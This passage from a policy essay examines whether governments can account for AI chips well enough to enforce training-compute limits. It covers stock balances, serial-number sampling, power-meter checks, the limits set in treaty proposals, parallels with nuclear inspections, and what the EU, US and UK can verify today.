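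| Item | Millions of H100e |
|---|---|
| Stock on 1 January | 9.0 |
| Production | +2.0 |
| Imports | +6.5 |
| Exports | −0.5 |
| Retirements | −0.5 |
| Expected stock on 31 December | 16.5 |
| Declared stock on 31 December | 15.0 |
| Unexplained difference | 1.5 |

The unexplained difference of 1.5 million H100e is 10% of the declared stock. If that hardware exists and someone is using it for a secret training run, at 989 teraFLOP/s per H100e and 40% utilisation, it would perform 5.9 × 10²⁰ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California and New York, in about 47 hours.

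Ordinary mistakes could also produce a gap of that size. If the declared inventory dates from 30 November and the stock grew by the same amount each month, the missing month accounts for about 0.6 million H100e. If the inspectors calculated imports from revenue and overestimated them by 10%, that accounts for another 0.6 million. That would leave about 0.3 million unexplained.

Chips can be unaccounted for even when the balance shows no gap. Errors in different rows can cancel out, and chips missing from both the production records and the declared inventory leave no gap. The opening stock is a particular weakness because it depends on all the earlier records. If inspectors start with a figure a million chips too low, the balance can still show no gap in every later year.

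The 47-hour figure is also a worst case because it assumes that the missing chips all work and are connected well enough to train one model. A site with 1.5 million H100s would need about 2 gigawatts of power, so it would be very hard to hide. If the chips were spread over 150 unconnected sites of 10,000 each, any one site would need about 293 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The calculation also uses the H100's 16-bit speed, so it would underestimate the computing power of a stock with many of Google's older TPUs if their H100e values were based on 8-bit speed.

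Even so, a balance would have to be extremely accurate to rule out a hidden run. About 8,000 H100s at 40% utilisation can perform 10²⁶ operations in a year. Those chips would be 0.05% of a stock of 15 million chips, while the production and import estimates in a balance are often uncertain by 10% or more.

### Serial numbers and power meters

Inspectors could get more precise results by checking individual chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) propose using each chip's unique identifier to confirm that the right chips are in a data centre. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors track random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction.

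Random sampling can detect losses that a balance would not reveal. If 10% of 15 million chips were missing, a sample of 29 would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 8,000 were missing, the same chance would require a sample of about 5,600, which still seems manageable. But sampling requires a complete list of serial numbers, and many of the chips already sold may not be on one. Inspectors would also need good records of broken and scrapped chips. If 1% of chips had disappeared for innocent reasons, a sample of 5,600 would include about 56 of them, and inspectors could not easily tell which absences mattered.

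Scher and Thiergart also suggest comparing a data centre's power use with what its declared chips should need. This can reveal extra chips only if there are many of them, because the expected power use is uncertain. A site with 10,000 H100s needs 14 megawatts under the rule that a data centre draws about twice as much power as its chips. It needs 22 megawatts at the rate in Huang's example, in which a 100-megawatt site holds 45,000 Hopper chips. A site drawing 22 megawatts might therefore hold 10,000 chips with inefficient cooling or almost 16,000 with efficient cooling.

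### Limits in treaty proposals

Some researchers want governments to agree on an international limit for AI training, which would require much stricter checks than current laws do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one detailed draft. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP, and require any group of chips larger than 16 H100e to be moved into a monitored facility.

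The cluster limit is meant to make a banned run impractically slow on unmonitored chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need 731 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but this assumes the chips run constantly at their full rated speed. At 40% utilisation they would need about five years. Using 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast, would cut that to about two and a half years.

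The draft sets its schedule for registering existing clusters in a similar way. Governments would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day and clusters above 1,000 by day 10. A cluster of 1,000 H100s needs about 12 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at full speed, so inspectors would arrive shortly before it could finish a banned run. Clusters of 100 would follow by day 100, and those of 16 in the second year. Most chips are in large clusters, so Scher and colleagues expect governments to register most chips quickly, even though most clusters would take longer.

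*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this draft with seven other proposals. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, revised 2025) set much higher limits than the draft, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sets one in between. The other four, including proposals by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart, describe verification methods and don't set a limit.

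Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate the size below which inspectors are likely to miss a data centre. They conclude that public methods can find most sites of 10,000 H100e or more if nobody is hiding them. The last column shows how long a 10,000 H100e site would take to reach each proposal's limit at 40% utilisation.

| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Time to reach the ban with 10,000 H100s |
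|---|---|---|---|
| Scher, Abecassis and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | Not set | 29 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 8 years |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 8 years |
| Four proposals on verification methods | Not set | Not set | |

A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, unlike one of 10²⁴, could therefore still be verified even if one site of 10,000 H100s went undetected. The higher limit is easier to verify because it allows far more training compute, up to a hundred times the EU threshold.

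The limits are less comparable than they look in the table. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ only as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny, although Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a ban. Aguirre counts the compute used to train a teacher model towards its student's total. Under his rule, the model in the earlier ledger would come to about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost three times the Commission's figure. Scher and colleagues convert operations to their 16-bit equivalent if this gives a higher total, so a run with 32-bit numbers would apparently count double.

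Some proposals also limit computing speed. Miotti and colleagues would ban anything above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, the peak speed of about 10,000 H100s at 16 bits. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s applies to running a model, not to the size of a cluster.

Any fixed limit also becomes less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same protection, negotiators would have to reduce the cluster limit from 16 H100e to about 5 after one year and to less than 1 after about two and a half years. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

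### The comparison with nuclear inspections

Several of these proposals use the control of nuclear material as a model. Ansari argues that governance hardware should meet a standard similar to that of International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections, under which tampering must leave evidence but need not be impossible. Scher and colleagues see a precedent for Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement that includes the United States. A similar arrangement could give chip inspectors the production records they need for a balance.

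Accounting for chips differs from accounting for nuclear material in two ways. First, the amount of nuclear material needed for a weapon changes little from year to year, while the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling. Accounting for all but 10,000 chips might be good enough today but inadequate in three years. Second, a developer can copy a finished model and move it elsewhere. Finding the missing chips after training ends would not bring the model back under control, so inspectors would have to detect a violation within weeks or even days.

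### What regulators can verify today

Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' own compute figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

The EU has the strongest legal powers. Developers must document a model's training compute, training time and energy consumption, and the European Commission can request these documents and further information. It can also require access to a model to evaluate it. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers who break the rules, including by giving incorrect or misleading answers. The threat of fines gives developers a stronger reason to report accurately, but it does not give the Commission a new source of data. Erben and colleagues point out that direct verification would require the regulator, or someone it trusts, to have access to the hardware.

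In practice, the Commission can look for contradictions among the compute, energy and time that a developer reports, and ask the developer to explain any it finds. It is much less likely to discover a false report whose figures all agree, or a run that the developer never declared.

Governments have only part of the information needed for a chip balance. The US Bureau of Industry and Security sees export filings and receives inventory reports from certain approved data centres. A full balance would also need records of domestic sales, retirements and resales between foreign countries. Presumably, neither Chinese nor American inspectors would accept the other country's records without checking them. Koopmanschap and Barten do not discuss how the two countries would verify each other's work.

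### Whether chip accounting can work

The best argument for chip accounting is that only a few companies can make the chips. TSMC has a near-monopoly on advanced chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, and one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their smallest features. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If they did, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

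That first search is the hard part. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. (They write "chips", but the figures match Epoch AI's totals in H100e.) They expect further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the total, although it was never meant to include smaller sites. Estimates of smuggled chips are even less certain. Scher and colleagues put the number of H100s smuggled into China at between 100,000 and 1 million.

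Small data centres are hard to find because they look like other buildings. A site with 10,000 H100s has large cooling equipment that satellites can see, but one with 1,000 can use the same kind as a hospital or hotel. In the only test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software for analysing satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four sites are too few to establish where detection fails, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. But the 10,000-chip figure assumes that nobody is hiding the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents.

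Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from the unknown part of the stock depends on how many unmonitored chips there are, not on their share of the total. A million H100e is about 5% of today's total, and will be less than 1% in two years if the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. That many chips could still reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days.

Fewer of the missing chips will work as they age, since AI chips last roughly three to six years, but better training methods will let each remaining chip do more. If half of the missing chips still worked after three years and training became three times as efficient each year, the remaining 500,000 could do as much training as 13.5 million can today. Waiting for the old chips to wear out would therefore work only if research into training methods also slowed sharply.

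Both sides have a point, but they are largely discussing different chips. The evidence supports tracking new chips, but not the claim that anyone could soon account for existing ones well enough to enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is more realistic, because a violator would need tens of thousands of hidden chips to reach it within a year or two. Governments could start recording the serial numbers and buyers of new chips before agreeing on any limit, and each year they wait, more chips enter the stock unrecorded.
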